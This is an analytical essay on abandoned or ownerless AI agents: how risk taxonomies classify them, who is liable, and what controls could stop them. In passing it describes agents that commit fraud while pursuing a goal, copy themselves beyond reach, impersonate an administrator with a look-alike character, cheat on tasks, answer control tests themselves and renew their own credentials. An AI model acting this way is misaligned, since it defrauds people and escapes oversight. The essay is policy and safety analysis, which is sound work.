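An ownerless agent could differ from a criminal's tool in the cause of the harm, because no person decided to do it, or in the remedy, because finding and punishing a person won't stop the agent. People often make these claims together, but either can be true without the other.

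### Where existing classifications put ownerless agents

*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) sorts the dangers of AI by cause. In malicious use, people intentionally do harm with AI. The AI race is a structural cause, because competition pushes companies and governments to deploy unsafe systems. Organisational risks are accidents, such as a laboratory leaking a model. The last category, rogue AIs, covers causes inside the AI itself and the difficulty of controlling agents far more intelligent than people.

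A criminal's tool and a released agent both belong under malicious use. Hendrycks and colleagues give ChaosGPT as an example of a released agent. A month after GPT-4 came out in 2023, an open-source project bypassed the model's safety filters and turned it into an agent instructed to destroy humanity. It collected research on nuclear weapons and posted tweets, but it could not carry out a long plan. Hendrycks and colleagues also expect some people to demand autonomy for chatbots they have grown attached to, so their category of malicious use includes people who mean no harm.

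An escaped agent is an organisational risk if a company leaked it by accident, and a rogue AI if it outwitted the people in charge. The dead woman's trading agent fits none of the four categories well, because she meant no harm and worked for no laboratory, and her agent is not far more intelligent than people. Its pursuit of "grow the balance" as far as fraud resembles proxy gaming, the extreme pursuit of a flawed objective, which is classed under rogue AIs. Fraudulent agents also keep running after lawful ones have gone broke, and this selection resembles the evolutionary pressures classed under the AI race.

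*The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024) collects 1,725 risks from 74 earlier documents. Where the descriptions allowed it, each risk was coded by whether a human or an AI causes it, whether the outcome is intentional, and whether it comes before or after deployment. In the March 2026 version, 42 per cent of the coded risks have an AI as the cause, 38 per cent have a human, and 21 per cent are "other", meaning that humans and AI cause the risk together or that the cause is unclear.

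Misuse is easy to code, as a human causes it intentionally. The trading agent's rumours could go in any of three places:

- **AI, intentional:** the agent decided to post them, and Slattery and colleagues count an outcome as intentional if it is an expected result of pursuing a goal.
- **Human, unintentional:** the woman decided to set the agent running, and did not expect this result.
- **Other:** the rumours came from her instruction and the agent's decision together.

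Slattery and colleagues acknowledge that assigning each risk to a human or an AI is a simplification, and that they have not tested whether outsiders would code new risks consistently. Their timing category does not separate misuse from abandonment, because harm from both occurs after deployment and the category does not distinguish harm that occurs after the deployer has gone.

They also sort risks by subject. They describe fraud, which they put under misuse, as using AI to gain a personal advantage over others, but no person gains from the dead woman's agent. The nearest alternative category is an AI pursuing its own goals in conflict with human goals or values. That category covers conflicts with ethical standards, such as the rumours, but the agent's goal of growing the balance was originally the woman's.

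The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 experts and published in February, divides risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. It classes loss of control as a malfunction, and the definition requires both that AI systems operate outside anyone's control and that regaining control be extremely costly or impossible. The trading agent meets the first condition. It does not meet the second while it stays on one server, but it might if it copied itself to several companies' machines.

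The report gives three conditions for such a scenario. AI systems must be able to undermine human control, they must tend to use that ability harmfully, and people must deploy them where they can do damage. The trading agent ended up outside anyone's control without meeting the first two conditions, because its owner died. It also doesn't fit the other category of malfunction, unreliability, because it carries out its instructions well.

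The two schemes also disagree about agents that people release deliberately. Hendrycks and colleagues classify deliberate release as malicious use. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* discusses people who direct an AI system to undermine control as part of loss of control, which it classifies as a malfunction, so deliberate release could fall under malfunctions there.

### Five tests

In the first of four cases, a fraudster uses an agent to email fake invoices to small companies. In the second, he dies and the agent keeps sending them. The third is the dead woman's trading agent, which she set up for a lawful purpose. In the fourth, a living trader's agent copies itself to a server she does not know about, and the copy spreads rumours.

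| Test | Fraudster using an agent | Fraudster's agent after his death | Dead woman's trading agent | Living trader's escaped agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who chose the harm? | The fraudster | The fraudster, at least at first | No person | No person |
| Whom can punishment deter? | The fraudster | The fraudster, while he was alive | Careless deployers, in advance | Careless deployers, including her |
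| Does the harm stop when the person is caught? | Usually | No | There is nobody to catch | Not unless she can help find the copy |
| Who can pay? | The fraudster | His estate, or the agent's wallet | Her estate, or the agent's wallet | The trader, or the agent's wallet |
| Which measure acts first? | Arrest, or closing his accounts | Takedown, or freezing the wallet | Takedown, or freezing the wallet | Takedown, perhaps with her help |

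Only the first of the five tests is about the cause. On the other four, which are about the remedy, the fraudster's agent after his death is more like the dead woman's agent than like itself when he was alive.

The threat of punishment can influence people only while they can still make decisions. Qu and colleagues argue that legal deterrence assumes an identifiable owner who remains accountable, and that people who act from curiosity, ideology or malice may not care about legal risk if an agent is cheap to launch. This is a good argument about people who release agents anonymously, but it is weaker for abandonment, because the dead woman was an ordinary, identifiable investor with property to leave. While alive, she would probably have followed a rule requiring her agent to stop if she no longer checked on it.

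Victims might recover more from an ownerless agent than from a living criminal. A fraudster who steals $100,000 may spend most of it before the police find him. If he dies before spending it, his agent spends money only on keeping itself running. At $168 a week, it would spend $8,736 in a year, leaving more than $91,000. The victims would still need a way to get the money out of the wallet and a legal right to it.

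The last test often overstates the difference between the cases. Many online fraudsters are anonymous or live where the police won't pursue them, which leaves their victims in much the same position as if the fraudsters were dead. Banks and hosting companies may therefore block these fraudsters long before anyone makes an arrest.

An abandoned agent that cannot copy itself is easier to stop for good than a living criminal. Deleting the agent from its only server ends the fraud, while blocking a criminal rarely stops him for good because he can open another account the next day. An agent that can copy itself may return as he would, and with its operator dead, no arrest can end the fraud.

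### When a criminal's agent outlives him

An agent that keeps committing fraud after its operator dies is hard to classify. The cause looks like misuse, because the operator decided to defraud companies and his death does not change that. If he had mailed a bomb and died before it arrived, people would not usually say that the bomb had gone rogue. But the remedy is different from the one for misuse, because there is no longer an operator to arrest or deter.

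Qu and colleagues mention Daniel Suarez's novel *Daemon*, in which a program keeps running after its creator's death and recruits people to kill two programmers who had been involved in its launch. If the creator planned the killings, they are his crime, even though he was dead when they happened. The recruits are criminals too, and the police can arrest them. Qu and colleagues point out that agents can already hire people for physical tasks through a platform called RentaHuman. If an agent hired people to commit crimes, investigators would have someone to question and punish, but the agent could replace anyone they caught.

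The fraudster's responsibility becomes less clear if his agent changes its methods. Traditional malware usually does one fixed job, but Qu and colleagues expect a self-sovereign agent to refine its tactics based on what works. Suppose companies stop paying the fake invoices, and the agent starts advertising flats that do not exist. If the fraudster told it to make money by any means, he chose the new fraud in general terms. If he told it only to send invoices, the fake adverts are more like the trading agent's rumours, a method the agent found while pursuing a goal someone gave it.

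An investigator would see little of this difference at first, because both dead people's agents would look like a stream of messages and a wallet that receives money. To protect the next victim, the investigator has to stop the agent without waiting to learn who set it up and why.

In the hard case, ordinary misuse causes the harm, but the usual remedy of catching the criminal no longer works. For the dead woman's agent, both the cause and the remedy differ from those in ordinary misuse.

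As far as anyone has reported, no person chose the July attack on Hugging Face, but OpenAI was still there to investigate its agents and restrict them. People often cite the attack as evidence both that agents can do harm nobody asked for and that nobody will be able to stop them, but it supports only the first claim.

### Whether "rogue" hides negligence

Some specialists don't see agents as a separate cause of harm, even when nobody told them to do it. In Gulf News' *Experts warn rogue-like AI bots could target critical global infrastructure*, Vishal Misra, a professor of computing at Columbia University, says the agents in this year's incidents "did exactly what they were trained to do". He blames extremely lax security, and says the agents communicated with one another because they were rewarded for it. Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a researcher at the security company SentinelOne and a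 member of OpenAI's Frontier Risk Council, regards the Hugging Face attack as negligence.

Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (2026) argues more broadly that the word “rogue” treats software as a person and obscures more important issues. Krueger (2026), however, used the word in the title of a commentary, *Rogue AI is already here*, published in March, months before the Hugging Face attack.

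The sceptics have a practical reason to care about the word "rogue". A company that admits negligence can change the agent's permissions or secure its passwords, but one that blames the agent's character has no obvious fix. Goncalves De Oliviera, in *What do the latest “rogue AI” security incidents mean for businesses?*, recommends both measures. He also sees a commercial motive in the companies' disclosures, which present them as responsible and may lead to rules that smaller competitors struggle to meet. TechRadar's *When AI agents go rogue, the law doesn’t disappear* predicts that the first legal question will be why the humans responsible let an agent cross a boundary, rather than what the AI was thinking.

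Qu and colleagues assume that agents keep the goals their developers gave them. If they are right, that supports the sceptics, because anything such an agent does can be traced to an objective a person chose. The dead woman could have told her agent to obey the law, and could have set it to switch off if she did not log in for a month.

However, tracing a harm to somebody's instruction does not make it misuse. The law has long treated a driver who kills someone because he did not check his brakes differently from one who runs someone over on purpose. If Guerrero-Saade is right about negligence, the attack on Hugging Face still did not result from a person's decision to attack it. His argument counts against blaming an agent's own will, but not against distinguishing ownerless agents from criminals' tools.

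Misra's account also leaves a gap between what training rewards and what an agent does. Techdirt describes OpenAI agents that used a public wiki as a message board and edited it under an administrator's name with one Latin letter replaced by an almost identical Cyrillic one. Training may explain this, but that does not mean a person decided that the agents should impersonate the administrator. The same is true of the trading agent, which committed fraud after its owner asked it to make a profit.

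The best reply to the sceptics is that proving a company was at fault would not stop an agent that is already running outside its control. In the Gulf News article, Anthony Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from new technologies, imagines an agent that has moved to hardware OpenAI doesn't control. He says nobody could turn it off, because it would either be paying for its own computing or using machines whose owners did not know it was there. Even if OpenAI's negligence explained how the agent got there, proving it would not remove the agent.

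The sceptics are right that "rogue" is a poor word for an abandoned agent, because it suggests that the agent broke away from its owner, when it was the owner who left. Qu and colleagues call self-sovereign agents a qualitatively new class of AI system. They assume that people set the agents' goals, so what is new must be the agents' ability to keep running without those people.

### Treating the agent as an insider

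Another response is that harmful agents need no new category, because organisations already have ways of dealing with untrustworthy staff. In *We Need to Talk About the Insider Risk from AI*, a 2025 paper for the British security think tank RUSI, Paul Martin and Sarah Mercer define an insider as a person who betrays trust by exploiting legitimate access for unauthorised purposes. They argue that the definition works for AI if "entity" replaces "person".

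They think the measures that protect against human insiders would also work against AI insiders. An organisation can vet an agent before giving it access, as it vets a new employee, and monitor it afterwards. It also needs managers who are responsible for both. They also warn that AI insiders will be harder to find than human ones, because an AI can take in more information and is better at spotting patterns that would help it avoid detection.

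Apollo Research's *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* applies the idea to the US government. Officials define insider risk as authorised access combined with actions that can damage national security. The definition does not require bad intent, since an insider can do harm unwittingly. This is a considerable advantage because a security officer can cut off an agent's access without first deciding whether the agent was malicious or its developer negligent.

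Apollo Research concludes that the risk from AI models with such access is "functionally indistinguishable" from the risk from human staff. Existing programmes miss it mainly because most of their rules refer to persons or personnel. The memorandum recommends testing models under adversarial conditions in the setting where they will work, monitoring them continuously, and adding controls that prevent harm even if a model gets past both.

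This approach suits an agent that an organisation has neglected. Staff already create their own agents on GenAI.mil, a US military platform with more than 1.3 million users. If an officer creates an agent and then leaves the service, the agent might keep its access to sensitive data. Security staff could close the agent's account, as they would a departing employee's.

The insider label fits the dead woman's agent much less well. An insider has access that an organisation granted and can withdraw, but she worked alone, and the people who bought the coin had not given her agent access to anything. Her hosting company and trading exchange had given it access, but only as they do for every customer. If that were enough to make the agent an insider, any customer who committed fraud would be one too.

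An agent may be an insider in an organisation until it escapes. Apollo Research includes self-replication and copying its own weights outside the organisation among the harmful acts an AI insider might attempt. Monitoring could catch the attempt. If it fails and the copy starts running on another company's machine, the original organisation no longer has any access to withdraw, and the other company never knowingly granted the agent access.

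### Whether ownerless agents are too rare to matter

Someone could accept that the cause and the remedy differ and still think governments should concentrate on criminals. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026*, published in November, lists misuse and crime among the risks already more pronounced in actual incidents. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that criminal groups were using AI in cyberattacks, while loss of control remained hypothetical and beyond the abilities of current systems. Experts disagreed about how likely loss of control was, and some thought it implausible.

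That report covers evidence published before December 2025, so it predates the attack on Hugging Face and this year's copying experiments. But nobody has yet recorded an agent that stayed beyond its developer's reach. An investigator would probably have helped fewer people this year by looking for ownerless agents than by looking for human fraudsters.

John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, gives a technical reason to expect ownerless agents to stay rare. He says in the Gulf News article that agents spreading from country to country would be a serious problem, but that this is unrealistic because today's smartest models need massive data centres. His argument is weaker for smaller models. Air and colleagues' agent spread between countries on a fairly small model, though only to prepared machines, and an agent doesn't need the smartest model to send fake invoices.

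Qu and colleagues reply that rare systems can still be important. Early malware, botnets and blockchains seemed marginal but had lasting effects. Agents that pay for themselves, copy themselves and are hard to shut down could likewise have effects out of proportion to their numbers. These precedents show that a marginal technology can become important, but they are selective, since many others stayed marginal.

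A stronger reply is that ownerless agents can accumulate if they last, even if few appear each year. Suppose criminals launch 1,000 fraudulent agents a year, spread evenly, and each runs for six months before somebody stops it. About 500 will be running at any time. Suppose another ten harmful agents become ownerless each year and each lasts five years. After five years, about 50 of them will be running. Ownerless agents would then make up 1 per cent of the new agents each year but 9 per cent of those in operation.

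Even with these invented numbers, criminals' agents outnumber ownerless ones by ten to one. The objection that ownerless agents are rare therefore remains fairly strong, unless they last much longer than assumed here or start copying themselves. If they did copy themselves, the number that people launched would be a poor guide to the number still running.

Incident records may undercount ownerless agents. A company that receives a fake invoice can report the fraud, but it can't tell whether the person who set up the agent is alive. Unless somebody traces the agent to its deployer, the incident will probably be recorded as ordinary crime. This possible undercount is no reason to think that there are many such cases.

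The importance of how rare ownerless agents are also depends on what a remedy costs and whom else it helps. A special police unit for ownerless agents would be hard to justify today. But a hosting company can use the same procedure to remove fraudulent agents quickly whether the fraudster is alive, is dead or never existed, so the decision to develop one depends much less on the number of ownerless agents.

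## Who is liable when an agent has no owner

Removing a fraudulent agent protects potential victims but does not compensate the people it has already cheated. Qu and colleagues point out that the law does not recognise AI software as a legal actor, so claims go to its developers, deployers or operators. They cite a Florida lawsuit over a teenager's suicide, in which a federal judge in 2025 let product liability claims proceed against the developers of an AI chatbot. The ruling did not decide whether the developers were liable, but the family knew whom to sue, which victims of an agent with no owner may not.

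An invented case helps to compare the rules. A small Delaware corporation sets up an agent to buy software licences in bulk and resell them online for cryptocurrency. It tells the agent to keep sales up and pay its own bills. On 1 January the corporation dissolves and pays its last $20,000 to its only shareholder, who is also its director. She forgets about the agent. On 1 June the agent's supplier closes, and the agent starts selling licence codes that do not work. Ten people a day buy one for $200, until the agent's host suspends the server after 100 days. The 1,000 buyers have lost $200,000, and the agent's wallet holds $150,000.

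### Suing the company that left the agent running

The victims paid for licences and got nothing, so they would normally seek a refund from the seller, which is listed on the website as the corporation. Delaware law generally lets people sue a corporation for three years after it dissolves, but shareholders do not have to return more than they received when it closed, which here was $20,000, or $20 per victim.

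In England, a dissolved company's remaining property passes to the Crown. That would presumably include any agent the company owned, so the agent would still have a legal owner. But the Crown would not know that it owned the agent, and nobody would be in charge of it.

A negligence claim might reach the director's own money. The victims would have to prove that she owed them a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused a loss she should have foreseen. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026) draws on the Restatement (Third) of Agency, an influential summary of American common law. Under one of its rules, a person who works through an agent is liable for harm caused by her own negligence in choosing, training, retaining or supervising that agent. The rule was written for human agents, but Kolt suggests a comparable one for people who design, deploy and supervise AI agents. Such a rule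 would fit this case, because the director kept an agent on and stopped supervising it.

Her best defence is that she could not have foreseen the fraud. Kolt doubts that a foreseeability requirement suits AI agents, whose behaviour is hard to predict. The requirement would favour the deployers of the most erratic agents, who could most easily claim that they did not foresee the harm. But the defence should weaken as evidence about how agents behave accumulates. METR has already reported that agents often cheat when they cannot complete a task honestly, and an agent told to keep up sales without a supplier is in that position.

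Many courts also restrict negligence claims for purely financial loss. If the agent had driven a van into a customer, that customer would have a stronger claim against the director than someone who lost $200 would. Even if the victims won, the director might not have the $200,000 to pay them.

The EU's AI Act aims to prevent harm by giving duties to deployers. Once the relevant rules take effect, deployers of high-risk systems will have to assign competent people to oversee them, monitor how they run, suspend them if they present a serious risk, and keep their logs for at least six months. A deployer who did all this would be unlikely to forget an agent. But these duties apply only to certain uses, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and not to reselling software. The Act also excludes people who use AI for personal, non-professional activities from its definition of a deployer. That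 might exclude a woman who set up an agent to trade her own savings and then died.

### Agency law without a principal

Agency law covers people who act on behalf of others. The person who gives the instructions, called the principal, is often liable for what the agent does. Under the Restatement, a computer program cannot be a principal or an agent. It is an instrument of whoever uses it. Kolt notes that the Restatement qualifies this with the words "at present" and that some scholars disagree with it. He uses agency law to analyse the problems AI agents cause, but does not argue that courts should apply it to them directly.

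Applying agency law directly to AI agents could reward abandonment, because a principal's liability depends partly on how much control she has over her agent. Kolt quotes a warning from another legal scholar, Matthew Oliver, that operators could then avoid liability by failing to control their programs. The director who forgot her agent would be less likely to be held liable than one who checked on it every week.

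Agency law also normally leaves somebody to sue when the principal disappears. Suppose a human salesman kept selling fake licences after the corporation closed. Under the Restatement, an agent's authority can end once he should reasonably conclude that his principal would no longer agree to what he is doing. The salesman would then be acting for himself, and his victims could sue him. Software cannot be liable because it is not a legal person.

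Punishing the agent would not deter it either. Kolt explains that AI agents do not, by default, value money or freedom, so fines and imprisonment give them no reason to behave. Developers could build agents that do value these things, but that might make matters worse. An agent that cared about its own money would have a conflict of interest with its owner, and one that cared about its freedom would have a reason to resist shutdown.

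Kolt proposes dividing liability according to who could have prevented the harm and who has the resources to put it right. In the licence case, the director could have prevented the fraud by turning off the server, but she has little money. The developer of the agent software may have plenty, and could have made the agent stop when its owner no longer responded, but the developer knew nothing about this particular agent.

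This approach would shift liability towards developers whenever deployers disappear. That seems fair if the developer left out a safeguard that would have been easy to add. It is harder to justify if the developer included one and the deployer removed it, which anyone with some technical skill can do to an open-weight model.

### Suing the developer

In a product liability claim, the victim has to show that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage, but usually not that the manufacturer was careless. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which member states must write into national law by 9 December 2026, makes clear that software counts as a product. When courts decide whether a product is defective, they must consider the effect of any ability it has to keep learning after it goes on sale. A developer therefore cannot escape liability just by showing that an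 agent behaved well when it was released.

The 1,000 victims would still get nothing under the directive, because it covers death, injury, property damage and the loss of personal data files, but not purely financial loss. It applies only to products that go on the market or into service after 9 December 2026. It also excludes free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, which might include a hobbyist's agent program.

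The directive allows member states to set up schemes, preferably not publicly funded, to compensate victims when the businesses liable for a defective product are insolvent or have closed. These schemes would cover only the kinds of damage the directive covers, but a similar fund for financial losses would be useful in the licence case, where the main problem is that the corporation has no money left.

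Most American courts also do not allow product liability claims for purely financial losses. AB 316, a California law in force since January 2026, gives victims some help by barring defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. Defendants can still argue that they did not cause the harm, that they could not have foreseen it, or that someone else shares the fault.

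AB 316 would add little to a claim against the dissolved corporation, because the obstacle to that claim is the corporation's lack of money, not the strength of its defence. It could matter more against the developer, if the victims found a legal ground for claiming financial losses.

Claims against developers become weaker as an agent changes. Qu and colleagues warn that an agent may copy itself, change its strategies and alter its own settings until its behaviour has little to do with the original design. Suppose a third-generation copy of the licence agent committed the fraud, using a different open-weight model and sales tools that earlier copies had rewritten. The developer of the first model could argue that its product was no longer involved. AB 316 would not block this argument, because the developer would be disputing that it caused the harm, not claiming that its AI acted autonomously.

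The director would find it harder to use this argument. She left a program running with money and the ability to change itself, and every later version followed from that decision. She could still argue that the particular fraud was unforeseeable, but not that she had nothing to do with the agent.

Kolt considers holding developers of agents built for a particular field to a higher standard of care, as agency law does for people with special skills. He worries that large companies such as OpenAI and Google would then avoid building these agents and leave the work to smaller companies with less money, whose agents might be less safe. Smaller companies are also more likely to have closed by the time anyone sues them.

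### Taking the agent's own money

The $150,000 in the wallet would cover three-quarters of the victims' losses. Stone and Stone note that people harmed by a robot may recover something if its owner is traceable and solvent, if it is insured, or if it has value that can be turned into money, such as hardware to sell. The licence agent has no hardware of its own, but its wallet holds more than seven times what the corporation paid its shareholder.

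Courts can sometimes order the return of money that a person has no right to keep, even if that person did nothing wrong. The victims could ask for this without proving negligence. Collecting the money is harder, because someone has to be able to move it. If the only copy of the wallet key is on the suspended server, the host must preserve it. Deleting the server would stop the fraud but might make the $150,000 impossible to recover.

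An agent's code may be harder to seize than its money. The US Treasury imposed sanctions on Tornado Cash, a service that mixes cryptocurrency payments to hide where they came from, after North Korean hackers used it to launder stolen money. Part of the service consisted of smart contracts, programs stored on a blockchain, which its developers had made unchangeable. The sanctions law allowed the Treasury to block foreign-owned property, but in November 2024, in Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury, a US appeals court ruled that these contracts were not property. The court reasoned that nobody could own them because no one could alter them, remove them or stop others from using them.

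If a builder put an agent's whole program into unchangeable smart contracts, the Treasury could not use that law to block the program, at least in the states where the ruling binds the courts. Few agents could run this way today, because their models do not run on a blockchain. The licence agent runs on a hosting company's ordinary server, so the ruling would not protect it. The court also did not decide that cryptocurrency cannot be property.

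The ruling also concerned only one sanctions law, so Congress could give the government power over programs that nobody owns, though this would not make the programs easier to switch off.

### Treating agents like pythons

Stone and Stone would deal with abandonment before anyone is harmed. They reviewed existing and proposed AI rules and found none that adequately anticipates abandoned machines or sets money aside for dealing with them. As a model, they use Florida's law on exotic animals. Florida requires a permit to keep wildlife, with an annual fee of $140 for species that may threaten people, and forbids anyone to release a non-native species without permission. Stone and Stone suggest similar rules for risky AI-driven machines:

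- **Registration:** owners would need a licence, each machine would carry a tag, and a register would record every owner from the manufacturer onwards.
- **An offence of uncontrolled release:** anyone who let a risky machine loose could face prosecution.
- **A bond or insurance:** money would be available for victims even if the owner had none.
- **Proof of control:** a regulator could require the owner to give the machine an instruction, and would treat it as abandoned if it did not obey in time.

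Registration would give the 1,000 victims the name of the corporation, which they already know from its website. Registration would be more useful for tracing an agent that a careless person had set up without giving a name, but a criminal who wanted to stay anonymous would not register.

The offence would work best against people who release agents deliberately. Forgetting an agent might not count as releasing it, and prosecutors could do little to a dissolved corporation and nothing to the dead woman. Lawmakers could cover all three cases by making it an offence to run a risky agent without arranging for it to stop, because the deployer would commit that offence while prosecutors could still charge her.

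Stone and Stone also suggest holding owners of the riskiest machines strictly liable, as the law often does with dangerous animals. Owners of less risky machines might be protected by a "one-bite rule", under which a pet's owner is liable only if she had reason to know that it was dangerous. The licence agent had cheated nobody before the corporation dissolved, so this rule would probably protect the director. The rule also assumes that an owner will learn of the first bite and then restrain the animal, but an abandoned agent could cause harm 1,000 times without its owner ever hearing about it.

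The comparison with pythons is weakest when it comes to copying, because a program, unlike a python, can copy itself with or without its tag. If the licence agent copied itself to a second server, both copies might carry the same registration number. An inspector who found the first copy under its owner's control would have no reason to look for the second.

A register might work better if regulators tied registration to hosting and payment accounts. An agent can copy its program, but it can't copy the money in its wallet, and it has to pay to rent each new server. This approach would miss copies on stolen machines or with foreign hosts that ignored the rule.

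Florida's experience with pythons supports acting early. Stone and Stone say that the state did not require owners to tag and sterilise captive pythons, and had no fund for removing escaped ones. By the time it acted, the snakes were established in the Everglades, and Stone and Stone think people are losing the fight against them. The case does not show that these measures work, because nobody knows whether tags and a fund would have stopped the snakes from becoming established.

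### How often to test, and how much to set aside

The proof-of-control test is the most promising of these proposals for dealing with abandoned agents, because a missing owner fails it automatically. The regulator does not have to find out whether the owner has died, gone bankrupt or forgotten the agent. Stone and Stone suggest that the test could be annual, monthly, daily or continuous, depending on the risk.

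A monthly test would have exposed the licence agent by early February, almost four months before the fraud began. But another agent might start cheating people on the day its deployer disappears. The table below assumes that it does, and that it cheats ten people a day for up to 100 days. It also assumes that the owner has seven days to respond to each test, and that the host suspends the agent as soon as she misses that deadline.

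| Time between tests | Average number of victims |
|---|---|
| One year | 880 |
| Three months | 525 |
| One month | 220 |
| One week | 105 |
| One day | 75 |

Once tests are weekly, making them more frequent helps less than shortening the time allowed for a response. But even careful owners sometimes miss deadlines. An owner with a 1 per cent chance of accidentally missing each test has an 11 per cent chance of missing at least one in a year if tests are monthly, and a 97 per cent chance if they are daily. A regulator would therefore need to send a warning before suspending an agent, which would also give fraudulent agents more time before suspension.

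Passing the test proves that the agent obeys instructions, but it doesn't prove that a person is watching it. An agent with access to its owner's email and passwords could answer the regulator's demand itself. The regulator could require something the agent does not have, such as a signature from a physical security key. Even then, the owner might pass the test for the copy she knows about while another copy runs elsewhere.

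Stone and Stone suggest that a bond and an insurance policy could achieve similar results, but the two would work differently in the licence case. Suppose one registered agent in every 1,000 causes a loss of $200,000 after its owner disappears, an average of $200 per agent. If each owner posted a $200 bond for her own agent, the licence agent's 1,000 victims would share $200, or 20 cents each. Repaying them in full would require a $200,000 bond for every agent, which few honest deployers could afford. Insurance spreads the loss, so a premium of a little over $200 per agent could repay all the victims.

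However, an ordinary insurance policy ends when the owner stops paying premiums, as a dissolved corporation does. A bond remains in place after the owner is gone. A fund could combine the advantages of both if every owner paid into it when registering an agent and it covered harm that happened after the owner disappeared.

A bond that is too small to compensate victims may still prevent abandonment. Stone and Stone suggest returning licence fees to owners who dispose of their machines properly. If the corporation had posted a refundable $5,000 bond, closing down the agent would have increased the shareholder's final payment by a quarter, giving her a good reason to remember to do it. If she had forgotten anyway, the bond would have paid each victim only $5.

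### Making the agent a legal person

Qu and colleagues consider giving self-sovereign agents a limited form of legal personality, similar to a corporation's. People could then sue an agent, and courts could fine it, order it to stop, or require it to carry insurance or post a bond. The agent would not gain human rights. This is meant to give victims a stable defendant that can hold assets and owe duties. In the licence case, victims could sue the agent for the $150,000 without first establishing what remained of the corporation.

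An agent may be able to get something close to this under existing company law. In 2014, Shawn Bayern, an American law professor, described a method. A person sets up a limited liability company, a business form whose members are not normally liable for its debts. She signs an agreement that the company will do whatever a program decides, then leaves, so the company has no members. Model legislation that many US states follow would normally dissolve such a company after 90 days, but Bayern argued the founding agreement could override this rule. It is uncertain whether courts would accept the arrangement.

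Lynn LoPucki, another law professor, took the possibility seriously and thought it dangerous. In *Algorithmic Entities* (2018), he argued that companies with no human controllers would do best in crime and terrorism, where their advantage over companies run by people is greatest. A company would also give an agent an identity behind which it could trade and build up wealth, and would make it easier for the agent to open accounts in its own name. LoPucki doubted that any one government could prevent this, because companies can move to places with looser rules and governments often do not know who controls the companies they register.

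Legal personality could also protect the people who profit from an agent. Suppose a builder sets up a company for the licence agent, puts in $1,000, and has the agent send her 30 per cent of its takings. The fraud earns her $60,000. If the victims can sue only the company, she may keep that money and lose no more than her $1,000. Qu and colleagues recognise that full personality could shield people from liability in this way. They would instead let courts freeze or seize the agent's funds and still hold liable anyone who materially helped to deploy it or benefited from it, especially if that person left out required safeguards.

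This would deal with the builder who takes a share, but it adds less in the original case, where the director earned nothing from the fraud and the corporation that deployed the agent is gone. Legal personality would help the victims only by letting them claim the agent's wallet, and courts could allow that without treating the agent as a person. Maritime law already lets people sue a ship for damage it caused and have it sold to pay them, even if its owner never appears in court. A similar claim against the wallet could return $150 to each of the 1,000 victims, provided someone could still move the money.

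## Limits on money, access and running time

A claim against an agent's wallet can only return money that people have already lost. Limits on what an agent may spend, which services it may use and how long it may run could stop the agent earlier. In the licence case, even a limit that took effect slowly could have stopped the agent during the five months before the fraud began.

Such limits are most reliable when the agent cannot ignore them. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, recommends building rules into the system instead of relying on prompts. If an agent shouldn't use a tool, the deployer should block the tool instead of just telling the agent not to use it. This matters more once the deployer has gone, because nobody will notice if the agent stops following an instruction.

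### Budget caps

A model company, a cloud host or the deployer can cap what an agent spends. OpenAI and Anthropic, for example, have sold access to their models as prepaid credit, so an agent's requests fail when the credit runs out unless the customer has turned on automatic top-ups. On the large cloud services, a budget has more often been a warning. The company emails the customer when spending reaches a set amount but keeps the server running, so the warning does not stop the agent if the customer has died.

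An agent that costs $1 an hour to run and has a $50 spending cap will stop after 50 hours, unless it can earn money into an account it controls. If it earns 60 cents an hour and spends that on computing, it draws only 40 cents an hour from the capped account and lasts 125 hours. If it earns $1 an hour, it doesn't need the capped account. The licence agent paid its bills from its sales, so a cap on the corporation's card would not have stopped it.

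The cap also has to apply to total spending, because a cap of $50 a month would let the same agent run for 50 hours every month for as long as the account had money.

Spending caps are good at ending expensive mistakes. *Governing What You Cannot Observe* (Marín and Chaudhary, 2026) mentions agents in Shapira and colleagues' experiment that got stuck in loops lasting nine days. At $1 an hour, such a loop would cost $216, and a $50 cap would end it on the third day. A loop of short messages might cost much less and never reach the cap. Fraud can also stay under a cap, since sending a thousand fake invoices takes little computing.

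For ordinary users, the main drawback of a spending cap is interruption. An agent that runs all week at $1 an hour costs $168, so its owner would have to raise a $50 cap more than three times a week, and work would stop if the money ran out while she was asleep. Many owners would choose a larger cap to avoid this, but a $5,000 cap would let an abandoned agent run for almost seven months.

### Credentials that expire

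A credential is a password, key or token that an agent presents to use a service. The service can make it expire unless a named person, such as the deployer, renews it. A credential that lasts 7 days stops working within 7 days of the deployer's last renewal. In the licence case, a weekly renewal requirement would have cut off the agent's access to its online shop by 8 January.

Official guidance supports this limit more clearly than most of the others. IMDA recommends that permissions last only for a set time or session and that agents not be able to transfer them. It also advises organisations to keep a central list of their agents' identities and remove those they no longer need.

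The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) takes a similar view. On 27 October it published ten principles in *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026). Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* reports that they call for access that is minimal, temporary and revocable, and for every agent to be traceable to whoever launched it. An earlier post in the same series, *Back to the Future* (Fisher, 2026), dealt with credentials. @IT's *ヒューマン・イン・ザ・ループ万能説崩壊 NISTが提唱するAIエージェント運用のあるべき姿* reports that NIST recommended short-lived credentials for agents that run only briefly, and warned that anyone who obtains a leaked long-lived key could use it.

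The 7-day limit works only if the agent can't renew or replace its permissions. An agent that reads its owner's email and knows her password could click the renewal link itself. It could also find an old key in a settings file, a danger NIST raised in the same post. Or it could use its seven days to create a new key with no expiry date. A service could prevent the last of these by making every key the agent creates expire when the permission used to create it expires.

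A cryptocurrency wallet's key does not normally expire. But some wallets are programs on a blockchain, and with these the owner can give the agent a temporary key and keep the permanent one.

IMDA's advice would tie each agent's identity to a person, a department or a supervising agent. This leaves a gap, because if a supervising agent renewed the licence agent's permissions, both could keep running after the corporation had gone. To close the gap, somebody would have to make sure that the chain of supervision ended with a living person.

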